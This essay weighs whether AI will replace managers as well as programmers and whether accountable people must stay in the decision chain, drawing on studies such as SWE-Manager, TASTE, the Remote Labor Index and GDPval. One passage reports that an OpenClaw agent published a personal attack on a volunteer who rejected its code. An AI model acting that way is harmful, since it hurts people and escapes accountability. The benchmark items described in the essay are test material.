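# Whether AI that matches programmers will also replace managers, and whether accountable people must stay in the chain of decisions

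## The two arguments and the terms they use

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of a programmer's work. People who follow the technology disagree about what this means for those who direct programmers. The substitution claim is that AI able to replace programmers will, with suitable training, also replace other white-collar workers, including product owners and managers. The opposing chain-of-command argument is that a company is a chain of delegated decisions, and that people who bear the consequences must exercise judgement throughout the chain.

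The two sides often argue about different things, one mostly about what AI can do and the other about who is accountable for decisions. Even if a model could pick products better than any human, its owners might still want a person to answer for the choice. A person could also sign off on every decision without improving any of them. So any real case raises the questions of whether the AI could do the manager's job and what human accountability added.

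### One decision on its way through a company

A hypothetical firm sells payroll software to small businesses. Its director sets aside two million dollars to win restaurants as customers, and a manager assigns eight engineers to the effort. The product owner, who decides what a software team builds and in what order, talks to some restaurants and chooses, from a list of thirty features, a tool that works out staff tips and the tax due on them. While building it, an engineer settles small matters that nobody above her mentioned, such as what happens when a waiter works at two branches in one night.

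Every step here is a delegation, which means handing a task to another person or system together with some authority to decide how to do it. The director does not choose the feature, and would probably choose badly if she tried, but she can still require the people below her to justify their choice. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of what different disciplines mean by accountability, reports a political scientist's view that whoever hands over a power of decision keeps the right to demand reasons for its use and to punish bad answers, if necessary by taking the power back. In management, this kind of accountability goes back to the audit of estates, where a steward had to show the owner true accounts.

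Formal authority in the firm is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the outcome. The director has formal authority over the tip calculator because she could veto it, but the product owner has most of the real authority because he did the interviews. When he approves the finished feature for release, he gives a sign-off, which is a named person's approval that a decision needs before it takes effect. The value of a sign-off depends on whether the signer knows enough to refuse. Knowing enough becomes harder with a larger span of control, which is the number of people or AI agents a manager directs.

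Suppose the calculation is wrong and restaurants underpay their tax for a year. The firm may face liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm or suffer a penalty. The product owner may owe nothing in law and still lose his bonus or his job. Economic accountability is the wider term, and it means standing to lose money, position or reputation if a decision goes wrong. All four people have some of it, but even in this all-human company it isn't in proportion to what they decided. The shareholders, who decided nothing, may lose the most.

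### The substitution claim

In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) makes the best-known version of the claim. Shumer, who runs an AI company, describes telling a model what application he wants, leaving his computer for four hours and coming back to finished work. He argues that lawyers, accountants and doctors are next because AI is "a general substitute for cognitive work". The essay drew more than 55 million views in a day, according to Kahn (2026), the AI editor of *Fortune*, in a rebuttal titled *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*.

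Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, had made a more precise version of the case in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They argued that existing training methods would automate white-collar work within about five years, without a further breakthrough, given enough data on each job. Even if developers had to teach the model every task separately, they said, the salaries at stake would far exceed the cost. A start-up called Mechanize is acting on a similar idea by building simulated workplaces in which AI agents can practise. Zvi's *You Better Mechanize* quotes the company's announcement, which puts the market at the 18 trillion dollars a year that American workers earn. Douglas and Patel are investors in Mechanize, and Shumer sells AI products, so all three have a financial interest in the subject.

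Laid out as premises, the claim is this:

1. Models match programmers at programming.
2. The roles above the programmer need the same abilities, or developers can train models for them in the same way.
3. Firms put a model in a role when that costs less than paying a person.

If all three hold, firms will replace product owners and managers as well.

The premise that AI matches programmers is the best supported of these. Kahn, though a critic, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both credit AI with writing most of the code behind their recent models. The premise would still be false if programming is more than producing code that passes its tests. Kahn cites developers who find AI-written code inefficient and insecure. *Will AI replace coders* (Vredenburgh and Wong, 2026) draws on interviews in which technical workers described answering for the product as part of the job. One database manager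 insisted that "the ultimate output is my responsibility". However, engineers also make small product decisions, such as how to handle the waiter at two branches, so a model that does the engineer's whole job is already making such decisions.

Most of the dispute is about whether the training that improved coding models will also work for managers' work. Developers have improved coding models largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, an automatic procedure scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards what scored well. This method depends on verifiability, meaning how easily and reliably someone can check the result of a task. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that more verifiable tasks are easier to train for, and lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution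 is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it yields a graded score. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a post that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) republished, asks only whether the model can start afresh, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each.

The engineer's work on the tip calculator passes. If a full set of tests takes ten minutes, one machine running them back to back can score about 26,000 versions in six months. The product owner's choice of that feature yields one result in the same six months, and that result is hard to interpret. Sales may have risen because a rival raised its prices, and nobody will learn how the other twenty-nine features would have sold. Kahn makes the same point about other professions, observing that law has no compilers and a medical treatment plan has no unit tests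 (small automatic checks that programmers run on pieces of code).

Defenders of the substitution claim have several answers. Douglas thinks distant outcomes are often easier to judge than intermediate steps, because whether a website makes money is a plain fact, though this helps only if the model can get far enough to earn some. Bricken adds that people practise the hard parts of a long task separately, and that models could too. Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for an exam. Developers are already trying a version of this by paying professionals to grade AI work. But in one OpenAI test that Kahn cites, experts agreed with one another on only about 71% of verdicts. Models trained on such grades also learn what experts approve of, which may differ from what customers will buy.

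I think the best available reply is that human product owners learn from the same thin evidence. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who builds AI start-ups, described their situation in remarks reproduced in ArnoldIT's *Can Human Managers Keep Up with AI-Assisted Coders?* (2025).

When a prototype took three weeks to build, the week spent waiting for users' reactions was a quarter of the cycle. Now the prototype takes a day, the wait is seven-eighths of the cycle, and Ng's teams are "increasingly relying on gut". Slow feedback makes training unlikely to lift a model as far above people in this role as it can in code. But people face the same slow feedback, so it doesn't show that a model would choose worse than they would. If general ability carries over from one field to another, as Shumer believes, a model may need little practice in the role.

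The premise about cost fails if the wage is only a small part of the costs being compared. A firm must also pay for supervision and mistakes. Kahn adds that many large firms cannot yet give AI agents access to the data and tools the work requires. Vredenburgh and Wong give the example of virtual reality headsets, which worked but never spread through offices as their makers expected, partly because the returns were unclear.

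Another objection is that AI will create new jobs. *AI Product Managers Will Be in Demand*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, predicts more work for people who decide what to build, provided engineers do not take over that work. O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* expects cheaper programming to create new services and demand. Both forecasts depend on people filling the new jobs. Shumer doubts they will, because AI is also improving at whatever displaced workers might retrain for. He concedes that roles in which someone must sign off and take legal responsibility will last longer, but he thinks this only delays their replacement.

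### The chain-of-command argument

An early statement of the opposing view is a typed page that people attribute to IBM and date to 1979. It says "A computer can never be held accountable" and, below that, "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision". Its origin is uncertain. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the image to a February 2017 Twitter post by someone who said it came from internal IBM training. By the accounts he collected, someone found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's archivist could not find the document, but this proves little because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud, in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, credits an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but offers no other evidence.

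The inference has a gap, because a person may still be able to answer for a decision made by a computer. A computer science professor interviewed as an expert for *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) compared AI to a dog. When a dog bites someone, the victim sues the owner.

 

Lawyers reason similarly. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a 2006 commentary on American agency law that treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kroll, in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, holds that a system's creators, operators and controllers can and must answer for its results. The IBM page's conclusion also depends on the premise that whoever makes a management decision must be the one who answers for it.

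There may also be nobody who can answer for an automated decision, since that depends on arrangements people make beforehand. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Trystan Goetze writes that blaming a person usually requires that they controlled the action and were in a position to know what they were doing. A firm that lets an opaque system decide by itself may have no employee who meets either condition. Goetze proposes that developers and users take responsibility as a parent does for a child, by explaining, apologising and repairing the damage. Nguyen and colleagues describe a case where even this was impossible for a time. An agent running on the open-source system OpenClaw published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, and for more than a week nobody could identify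 the person operating it.

The modern argument is that a company can safely delegate authority only to those who answer for how they use it. Answering for it requires having something to lose, and a model has nothing to lose, so people with something to lose must exercise judgement at each step. McDaniel (2026), an adviser at the research firm Gartner, makes a milder version of the argument in management terms. An AI can be "responsible" for doing a task, but the "accountable" owner of the result must remain human for now. His example is a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services, which the *Financial Times* attributed to an AI coding agent named Kiro. Amazon disputed the report and blamed the human supervisors who had let the code into production. This shows where Amazon placed accountability, but not whether the supervisors' judgement had added anything.

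### Four things accountability does

Accountability has four functions: it compensates people who are harmed, gives the decision-maker a reason to be careful, provides someone who can explain the decision, and lets others remove a bad decision-maker. Separating these functions helps show what a firm would lose by replacing the product owner with a model.

Compensation has to come from a party with money or insurance, and the firm can be that party whether a person or a model chose the feature. A model cannot compensate anyone because it owns nothing, but the product owner would not have repaid the restaurants' tax penalties out of his salary either.

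Whether a machine can care about punishment is a harder question. Bryson (2018), in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, argues that penalties deter people because humans have a deep aversion to isolation and loss of power. She writes that an engineer could fit a robot with a bomb that goes off after five minutes alone, and the robot would still have no motive to seek company. She concludes that the person who chooses to let a system run by itself must be the one to pay the fine or go to jail. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, replies that punishment is only a clumsy means to better behaviour, and that engineers can improve a computer's behaviour directly by monitoring and reprogramming it.

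Masley is right about the purpose of punishment, but retraining corrects only the errors that someone has noticed and can score, so it is weakest where results are slow and ambiguous, as they are for product decisions. A product owner who fears for his job has a reason to call a restaurant about a problem that nobody has measured yet. But Cranefield and Oren cite research finding that people who expect to answer for their actions become warier of change and take fewer risks, which is a drawback in someone whose job is to try new products.

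A model can partly explain its decisions. It can give reasons on request, at any length, and Bryson notes that a firm can log what a system perceived and decided more fully than it could ever record an employee's thinking. But a commenter on Masley's essay objects that an AI's account of itself may be a plausible story unconnected to the computation behind it, whereas human memory, however faulty, starts from thoughts that did occur.

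A firm can remove a model more easily than a person, since it can switch off every copy in an afternoon with no notice period, but someone must still want to do it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, treats updating the AI as the proper end of the accountability process, but insists that there is no accountability without sanctions, because sanctions compel the responsible party to make changes. So when a model takes over a job, there must still be a person with something to lose. That person is now whoever controls the model, who may sit several levels higher.

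### How much human judgement the argument requires

People who say that humans must stay in the chain may mean any of three things, and the weakest is that a person must answer at the top. In the payroll firm, the director would answer for everything while models did the work of the manager, the product owner and the engineer. This version is compatible with nearly everything the substitution claim predicts, and it is close to what outsiders already expect. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that outsiders blame the leaders of a hierarchy because the harm happened on their watch, even where a system of many agents leaves no single end to the chain of responsibility. The problem is that the director would answer for thousands of choices she never saw.

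A stronger position is that a person must make the high-stakes decisions. Bonderud quotes the consultant Guy Pearce, who considers lending decisions fairly low-stakes but thinks the order in which a hospital sees its patients could be a matter of life and death. On this view, a model may choose the colour of the payroll screens, but a person must approve anything that involves tax. But someone has to sort the decisions by their stakes first, and the decision about the waiter at two branches would have looked trivial. If a model does the sorting, the firm has already delegated a high-stakes judgement to it.

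The full chain-of-command argument is that a person must judge at every link, and only this version contradicts the substitution claim outright. It is appealing because details that are costly to miss turn up at every level, where a distant director will not notice them. But adding people does not reliably add accountability. Pearce warns that when everyone shares accountability, often no one is accountable. Kahn expects reviewers to grow complacent as AI errors become rarer, and McDaniel doubts that people can keep up with the volume of output. Nguyen and colleagues use "nominal responsibility" to describe the position of a person who is responsible on paper but lacks the authority to intervene.

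A product owner who approves three hundred of a model's proposals a day may have formal authority over them but be unable to use it, in which case most of the real authority has passed to the model. The coders whom Vredenburgh and Wong interviewed feared becoming "babysitters" for AI in this way, and found it hard to stand behind work they had neither produced nor fully understood. To tell whether such a person is exercising judgement, one would need to know how long he spends on each proposal, how often he refuses, and whether his refusals turn out to be right.

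## Training a model to choose between engineers' proposals

Training a model on managers' decisions requires a record of those decisions, which few companies keep but open-source software projects do. Their maintainers, who control what goes into the shared code, often receive several competing plans for the same repair and say publicly which one they want. For *SWE-Manager*, Tan, Deng and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of these decisions and trained a small language model to make such choices. This directly tests the premise that the methods behind coding models also work for the roles above the programmer.

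### The decision and the reasons people gave for it

The task starts with an issue, a report of a bug or a missing feature. It usually lists the steps to reproduce the problem, what should happen and what happens instead. Engineers then write proposals, each restating the problem, identifying its cause and describing the code changes that would fix it.

Tan and colleagues illustrate the task with a $250 issue from the public code of Expensify, which makes software for expense claims. The model receives the issue and several proposals that engineers wrote independently, and it must choose which one to build. It cannot open the code or run anything. If its choice matches the approach that the maintainers merged into the code, the model "earns" the $250. The money is only a score, so nobody loses anything if the model chooses wrong.

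The choice is hard because more than one proposal may work. Suppose the hypothetical payroll firm's tip calculator crashes when a waiter's shift runs past midnight. One engineer proposes a two-line check that splits the shift in two before the calculation starts. Another wants to rewrite how the program stores dates, which would also fix similar faults that no customer has reported. Either would stop the crash. The check is easy to test. The rewrite removes the cause, but it changes code that the tax returns depend on.

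To see how maintainers settle such questions, Tan and colleagues gathered 2,852 issues with 7,500 proposals. Every issue had at least two proposals, and the maintainers chose between them before anyone changed the code. Two of the researchers then read the discussions of 339 issues, enough to estimate shares of the whole collection to within five percentage points. Each researcher noted the main reason for each choice, and they settled their disagreements by discussion.

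| Main reason for choosing a proposal | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Small change, easy to check, unlikely to break anything else | 86 | 25.4% |
| Removes the cause and not just the symptom | 68 | 20.1% |
| Fits the project's engineering rules | 42 | 12.4% |
| Limited in scope and practical to carry out | 32 | 9.4% |
| Also cures similar faults elsewhere | 31 | 9.1% |
| Better matches the product's intended design | 26 | 7.7% |
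| Copes better with unusual cases | 20 | 5.9% |
| Quicker to deliver than an equally good rival | 14 | 4.1% |
| Easier to extend later | 13 | 3.8% |
| Urgent problem that needs a fast remedy | 7 | 2.1% |

Tan and colleagues group the small changes, limited scope, unusual cases and urgent remedies under risk and safety. Together these account for 145 decisions, or 42.8%. People who have to answer for breakages are likely to be this cautious, and in the research mentioned earlier, people who expected to justify their actions took fewer risks. But such caution is also ordinary good engineering. The discussions don't show how much of it comes from accountability and how much from good practice, but either way, a model trained on these choices learns the caution of people who had a reputation to lose.

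### How the training worked

Tan and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, a freely available model that is small by current standards, with eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used GPT-5, a much larger model from OpenAI, to prepare the training material. For each issue, they showed GPT-5 the proposals and the maintainers' choice and asked it for three texts: reasoning that compares the proposals and arrives at that choice, a short justification, and an improved plan, called a "golden proposal", that combines the best parts of all the proposals.

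So the maintainers supplied the answers, and GPT-5 wrote the reasoning after seeing them. A model trained on these texts will give fluent reasons for its choices, but they may not be the maintainers' actual reasons.

The training itself had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the small model practised reproducing GPT-5's texts word by word, which taught it the form of a good answer. Reinforcement learning followed, with an algorithm called DAPO. The formula that scored the model's own answers was

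r = 0.4 × choice + 0.2 × reasoning + 0.2 × justification + 0.2 × golden proposal

The choice term is 1 if the model picked the maintainers' proposal and 0 if it did not. Each of the other terms measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the model's text is to a reference text. A wrong pick will seldom outscore a correct one, because its texts would have to score more than two-thirds of a point higher on average. It is possible, though, since a wrong pick whose texts match the references perfectly scores 0.6 and a correct pick whose texts don't match at all scores 0.4. No term measures whether the chosen plan worked once it was built.

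Writing the golden proposal seems to have helped, since a version that Tan and colleagues trained without it chose worse throughout. They think that drafting a combined plan forces the model to compare the candidates closely. Skipping the supervised stage also hurt performance. The procedure ran on twelve Nvidia A100 chips, a type introduced in 2020, which supports Douglas and Bricken's argument that developers could afford to teach models one office task at a time. The expensive part was the record of decisions, which the maintainers had produced for free in this case.

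### How often the model agreed with the maintainers

Tan and colleagues tested their model, SWE-Manager-8B, on the manager half of SWE-Lancer, a standard set of test tasks that OpenAI built from paid freelance work. That half has 265 issues, none of which they had used in training. The model picked the proposal the maintainers had chosen in 141 cases, or 53.21%. GPT-5 scored 44.15% with the same instructions, and the small model scored 34.72% before they trained it.

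These figures are hard to interpret without the score from guessing, which depends on how many proposals each issue has. In the test, 39 issues have two proposals, 61 have three, 36 have four, 57 have five and 72 have six or more. Guessing would be right half the time on issues with two proposals, a third of the time on those with three, and so on, which gives between 22.7% and 27.3% overall, depending on how many proposals the largest sets contain. The trained model therefore scored about twice as high as guessing would. It matched the maintainers on 74% of the issues with two proposals and on 39% of those with six or more, where guessing succeeds at most 17% of the time.

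SWE-Manager's lead over GPT-5 is less certain than its gain from training. GPT-5 did better, at 47.2%, when it worked as an agent that could read the code. SWE-Manager was still ahead by sixteen issues out of 265, but that difference could be due to chance. On issues worth more than $2,000, the agent was ahead, with 52.38% correct. Reading the code apparently matters most when the stakes are highest, and the chain-of-command argument gives reason to expect the same of people. GPT-5 also dates from August 2025, and Tan and colleagues did not test the stronger models that followed it.

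An older result from the same benchmark, SWE-Lancer, has sometimes given the impression that AI manages better than it programs. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 44.9% of the manager tasks and only 26.2% of the coding tasks. The survey concludes that models do better in "evaluative managerial roles" than in writing code.

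The percentages measure different things. In a coding task, the model must write a repair that passes automatic tests, and a random guess would score zero. In a manager task, the model picks from a short list and is scored on whether its pick matches the original manager's choice. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet knew some of the manager answers and guessed the rest, and the lists were as long as those in the test above, its score of 44.9% would mean it knew between 24% and 29% of the answers, which is about its score on coding.

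Newer models have improved much more on the coding tasks than on the manager tasks, as Wei's rule about verifiable tasks predicts. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 solved 48.5% of the coding tasks, nearly double the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the manager tasks it reached 47.2% at best, an improvement of about two points. The comparison is rough because the researchers used different software to run the models. Disagreement among maintainers could also explain the small gain on the manager tasks. If two maintainers would often have chosen differently, no model can match the recorded choices much more often than a second maintainer would, and nobody has measured how often a second maintainer would match them.

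### Whether the model's plans led to working code

Tan and colleagues also put their model in charge of other AI agents. For each of 198 coding tasks, agents running on different models wrote three proposals. A manager model read all three and wrote a golden proposal, which a coding agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash had to follow. Automatic tests then checked the repair.

| Who wrote the plan | Issues fixed | Share | Value of issues fixed |
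|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Gemini 3 Flash worked alone) | 96 | 48.5% | $70,875 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 97 | 49.0% | $63,375 |
| SWE-Manager-8B | 110 | 55.6% | $69,875 |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 55.6% | $86,625 |

This test scores plans by whether the coding agent fixes the issue, so it is better evidence of competence than agreement with maintainers. Training clearly improved the small model's plans, and the agent fixed as many issues with them as with GPT-5's. With SWE-Manager's plans, the agent fixed 31 issues it had failed to fix alone, but failed on 17 it had fixed alone. If the plans made no difference, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The issues fixed with SWE-Manager's plans were worth slightly less money in total than those the agent fixed alone, because the 17 it lost were worth more on average than the 31 it gained.

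For 132 of the issues, at least one of the three models that supplied the proposals could find a fix alone, so a manager that always chose the right model would have led to more than 110 fixes. But the managed agent also fixed sixteen issues that none of the three could fix alone, which choosing between them could not have achieved. The advantage of training shrank when the number of proposals rose to four or five, because SWE-Manager's plans became less useful while GPT-5's held up better. Most of the issues in SWE-Manager's training had only two or three proposals.

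In this experiment, however, the coding agent followed the golden proposal, not the model's pick among the three candidates, so the 55.6% measures skill at writing plans rather than choosing between them. Tan and colleagues had a sensible reason for this design, since all three candidates might be wrong and a manager forced to choose one would then fail. SWE-Manager learned to write plans from golden proposals that GPT-5 had written, so it may owe its equal score with GPT-5 more to GPT-5 than to the maintainers.

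### Judging research proposals

Software suits this kind of training because most proposals concern a definite fault. Training is harder in AI safety research, which studies how to prevent AI systems from causing harm, because it may take years to learn whether a project was worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell which of two research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They did not train a model for this task, so their results show how well models do it with general ability alone.

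They began by having Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their differences and revised their scores.

Researchers' first opinions were nearly useless as an answer key, because before the discussions one researcher's preference agreed with another's 53% of the time, little better than chance. Baig and colleagues then kept only comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also capped how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the recorded preference on these pairs 77% of the time. Agreement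 was 83% when they counted only the 50 pairs that another single researcher had scored in full.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the recorded preference on 60% of the pairs. The others scored as low as about 41%. With so few pairs, any score between roughly 40% and 60% could come from guessing. Fable 5 did improve when it reasoned for longer, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

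Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both are at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. Their general ability had not carried over to choosing between engineers' proposals, which counts against Shumer's view that such ability carries over from one kind of work to another.

Some of the shortfall looks like bias that developers could correct. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Reversing the order of two proposals also changed the models' judgments, in some cases shifting their stated probability by 25 points.

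When *TASTE* was posted on a web forum, readers fairly objected that perhaps neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had given a considered opinion. By one reader's estimate, the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 had written out little reasoning and could not search the web. Unlike the models, the researchers could talk to each other. A manager with a budget to spend would presumably take longer than ten minutes, and more careful people might agree with one another more often, or might agree with the models.

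### What a record of past choices can teach

The experiments support a limited version of the substitution claim. Training on recorded choices works, at least where the choices follow a pattern. It raised a small model's agreement with maintainers from 35% to 53%. An employer who already trusts a technical manager might be content with a model that decides as she would have, including her habits and the local rules she applies. The model should then be judged against how often an equally trusted colleague agrees with her. Baig and colleagues measured something like that rate for researchers, but it is unknown for software maintainers, so 53% could be mediocre or close to the best possible.

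But a model's agreement with a past choice doesn't show that the choice was good. Maintainers chose each plan before anyone built it, and nobody built the plans they rejected. A model that imitates the maintainers will repeat their mistakes, and the scoring will count those mistakes as successes and any better choice as a failure. A model trained on thousands of decisions may average out individual maintainers' occasional lapses, but it can't correct an error that most of them shared.

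The researchers' disagreements show how much of their judgement depends on things that aren't in the record. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and found that some disputes had simple causes, such as one person misreading the text (17%) or not knowing about earlier work (9%). A model could avoid most of these. But in 23% of cases the two people expected different results from the same technique, and only running the research would settle who was right. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. There is no correct weighting for a model to learn until someone with the authority to do so decides what the organisation values.

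Models given examples of the researchers' past preferences often relied on shortcuts in their explanations, such as simple rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model that has learned what a manager likes can be useful, but it doesn't give her an independent check on her judgement.

Scoring by results avoids this problem, and models scored this way already do well at a related task. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each participant designed a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out, and drew conclusions from the results. The score depended on how much computing the experiments needed to reach a given level of performance. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. Unlike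 the models in the other two tests, Opus 5.5 could see how each decision had turned out before making the next one.

Developers could score software managers in a similar way. With coding agents, they can now easily build every proposal for an issue, including the ones a maintainer would reject, and run the same tests on all of them. The results would show which proposals fixed the fault and which broke something else, which would cover many of the reasons maintainers gave in their discussions. The tests would be much less useful for judging whether a proposal fits the project's rules or will be easy to extend, because poor choices there show up as extra work months or years later.

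Even a perfect score on such a test would not show that a model could do most of a product owner's job. Only 7.7% of the maintainers' decisions depended mainly on what the product should do for its users. The rest concerned how to carry out a repair that somebody had already judged worth paying for. Sherburn likewise fixed the research problem in advance and measured only how well a model pursued it. TASTE comes closer to a product owner's choice, because most of its pairs compare proposals on different questions, and there Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs. That is not far below the human estimate, but the model was predicting which project a researcher would like after ten minutes' thought, whereas a product owner has to find the one that customers will use.

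## Tests of complete professional assignments

Choosing between other people's proposals is only a small part of most professional jobs, but the substitution claim is about whole jobs. Many of its supporters assume that a model good at programming will also be good at other professional work. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving models complete assignments from many occupations and comparing their work with people's. In these tests, the best models fail most freelance projects but match experts on most office documents, and they meet about two-thirds of the requirements one research institute sets for its own staff.

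### Freelance projects from brief to delivery

The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of the projects from people who work through the hiring site Upwork. Each seller supplied the brief, any files the job required and the finished product. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, music, games and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours to complete and cost $200.

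An AI agent receives the brief and the files and must deliver finished work without asking questions. Three trained graders compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the graders consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

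The graders agreed with one another on 94.4% of verdicts, but nearly everything failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two graders who each passed a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the grading is sound. They rechecked every pass, and when two of them re-examined the AI's work on 50 randomly chosen projects, they found nothing that the graders had wrongly failed.

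In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. These were mostly cheap, worth 1.2% of the total value. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%. All of these models now have successors, so the best rate today is probably higher.

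Better models account for only part of the rise, because the agents also had a better setup in 2026. In 2025 an average attempt cost $2.34 in computing. In 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. A firm would make the same improvements, so the new figure is a fairer estimate of what AI can do, and the old one was probably too low.

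If every attempt by Fable 5 had used its full $150 budget, each success would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professional. Actual spending was lower because most projects finished within budget, and a firm would soon learn which projects not to give the AI. But someone would still have to check each delivery to find the good ones.

In one failed project, a client supplied an official floor plan, site photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A designer would normally make a three-dimensional model from the measurements and use software to render the pictures from it, so that they show a room someone could build.

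GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was a crude, misshapen block, so a client who liked the picture would have had no design to give a builder. Fable 5 drew a more accurate plan and a more detailed model, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept Fable 5's work as finished.

Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures in 2025 happened because agents could not check their own work. This is one reason skill at programming may not carry over to other work. A coding agent can run its program and read the error message, but an agent making an advertisement has to watch it and notice that the voice and the pictures don't match. Models learn verifiable tasks more easily, as Wei points out, and they also perform them more easily once trained.

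The automation rate understates how much remote work AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing projects because models could already do many of them. They also left out some programming work, such as the parts of a website that users never see, because graders could not inspect it in a web browser. The remaining projects are weighted towards work that people judge by eye or ear.

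### Why longer projects are not harder

In programming, the time a person needs for a task is a good guide to whether a model will succeed. A longer program takes more steps of much the same kind, and the model can go wrong at each one. A model with a 98% chance of completing each hour's worth of human work would have an 82% chance of completing a ten-hour task and a 45% chance of completing a forty-hour task. Researchers therefore often describe a model by its time horizon, the length of task it can reliably complete. If the same pattern held for all kinds of work, one could extend the trend in time horizons to forecast when AI would be able to complete projects that take months.

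On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that AI success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a project took humans increased. The kind of project matters more than its length. Models still cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a trained musician can do quickly, and a model that cannot identify the notes accurately will fail on a short song as well as a symphony. But models can finish some illustrations and programs in minutes that would take a person hours.

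GPT-5.5 passed only fifteen projects in all, too few to rule out a modest decline. Length may also start to matter once models acquire the skills they now lack. For now, though, a model's time horizon in programming is a poor guide to when it could replace a manager. One would first need to know which abilities the manager's work requires and whether the model has them.

### Office documents

Much of what a manager produces is closer to the tasks in GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025. It covers 44 occupations, including sales managers, financial managers, operations managers and project management specialists. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. The model receives a request with reference files and produces a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other experts in the occupation compare it with a professional's version without knowing which is which, and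 the model succeeds if they prefer its version or rate the two equal.

In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had succeeded in 70.9% of comparisons, and its later models have scored higher. Yet GPT-5.2's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. Since the model is the same, almost all of the difference must come from the tests.

The tests involve different work and apply different standards. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. These depend mostly on text, which language models handle best. An expert comparing two reports may prefer the AI's because it is clearer or better laid out, whereas a client who ordered an eight-minute video will reject one that lasts eight seconds, however good it looks. The disagreement Kahn cited among OpenAI's experts also arose on GDPval, which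 suggests that many of the test's wins and losses were close.

The higher score is more relevant to whether AI could replace product owners, because they write specifications, compare costs and summarise customer feedback, and seldom do tasks such as modelling a bathroom. But there is little evidence about managers in particular. OpenAI's public portion of GDPval has only five tasks for each occupation, so one or two different tasks could greatly change a score for financial managers alone. A good budget or sales plan also shows only that the model can write up a decision when someone has supplied the facts.

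### A research institute tests its own jobs

Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. The idea began with Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his tasks over to AI agents. They failed at every one, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade. The institute has since made this a regular test, the Epoch Automation Reports. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes five kinds of task, including graphic design and planning research projects.

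The models have to find the relevant background and use the necessary tools, much as an employee would. Epoch grades the work against the requirements it would apply to a human colleague. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

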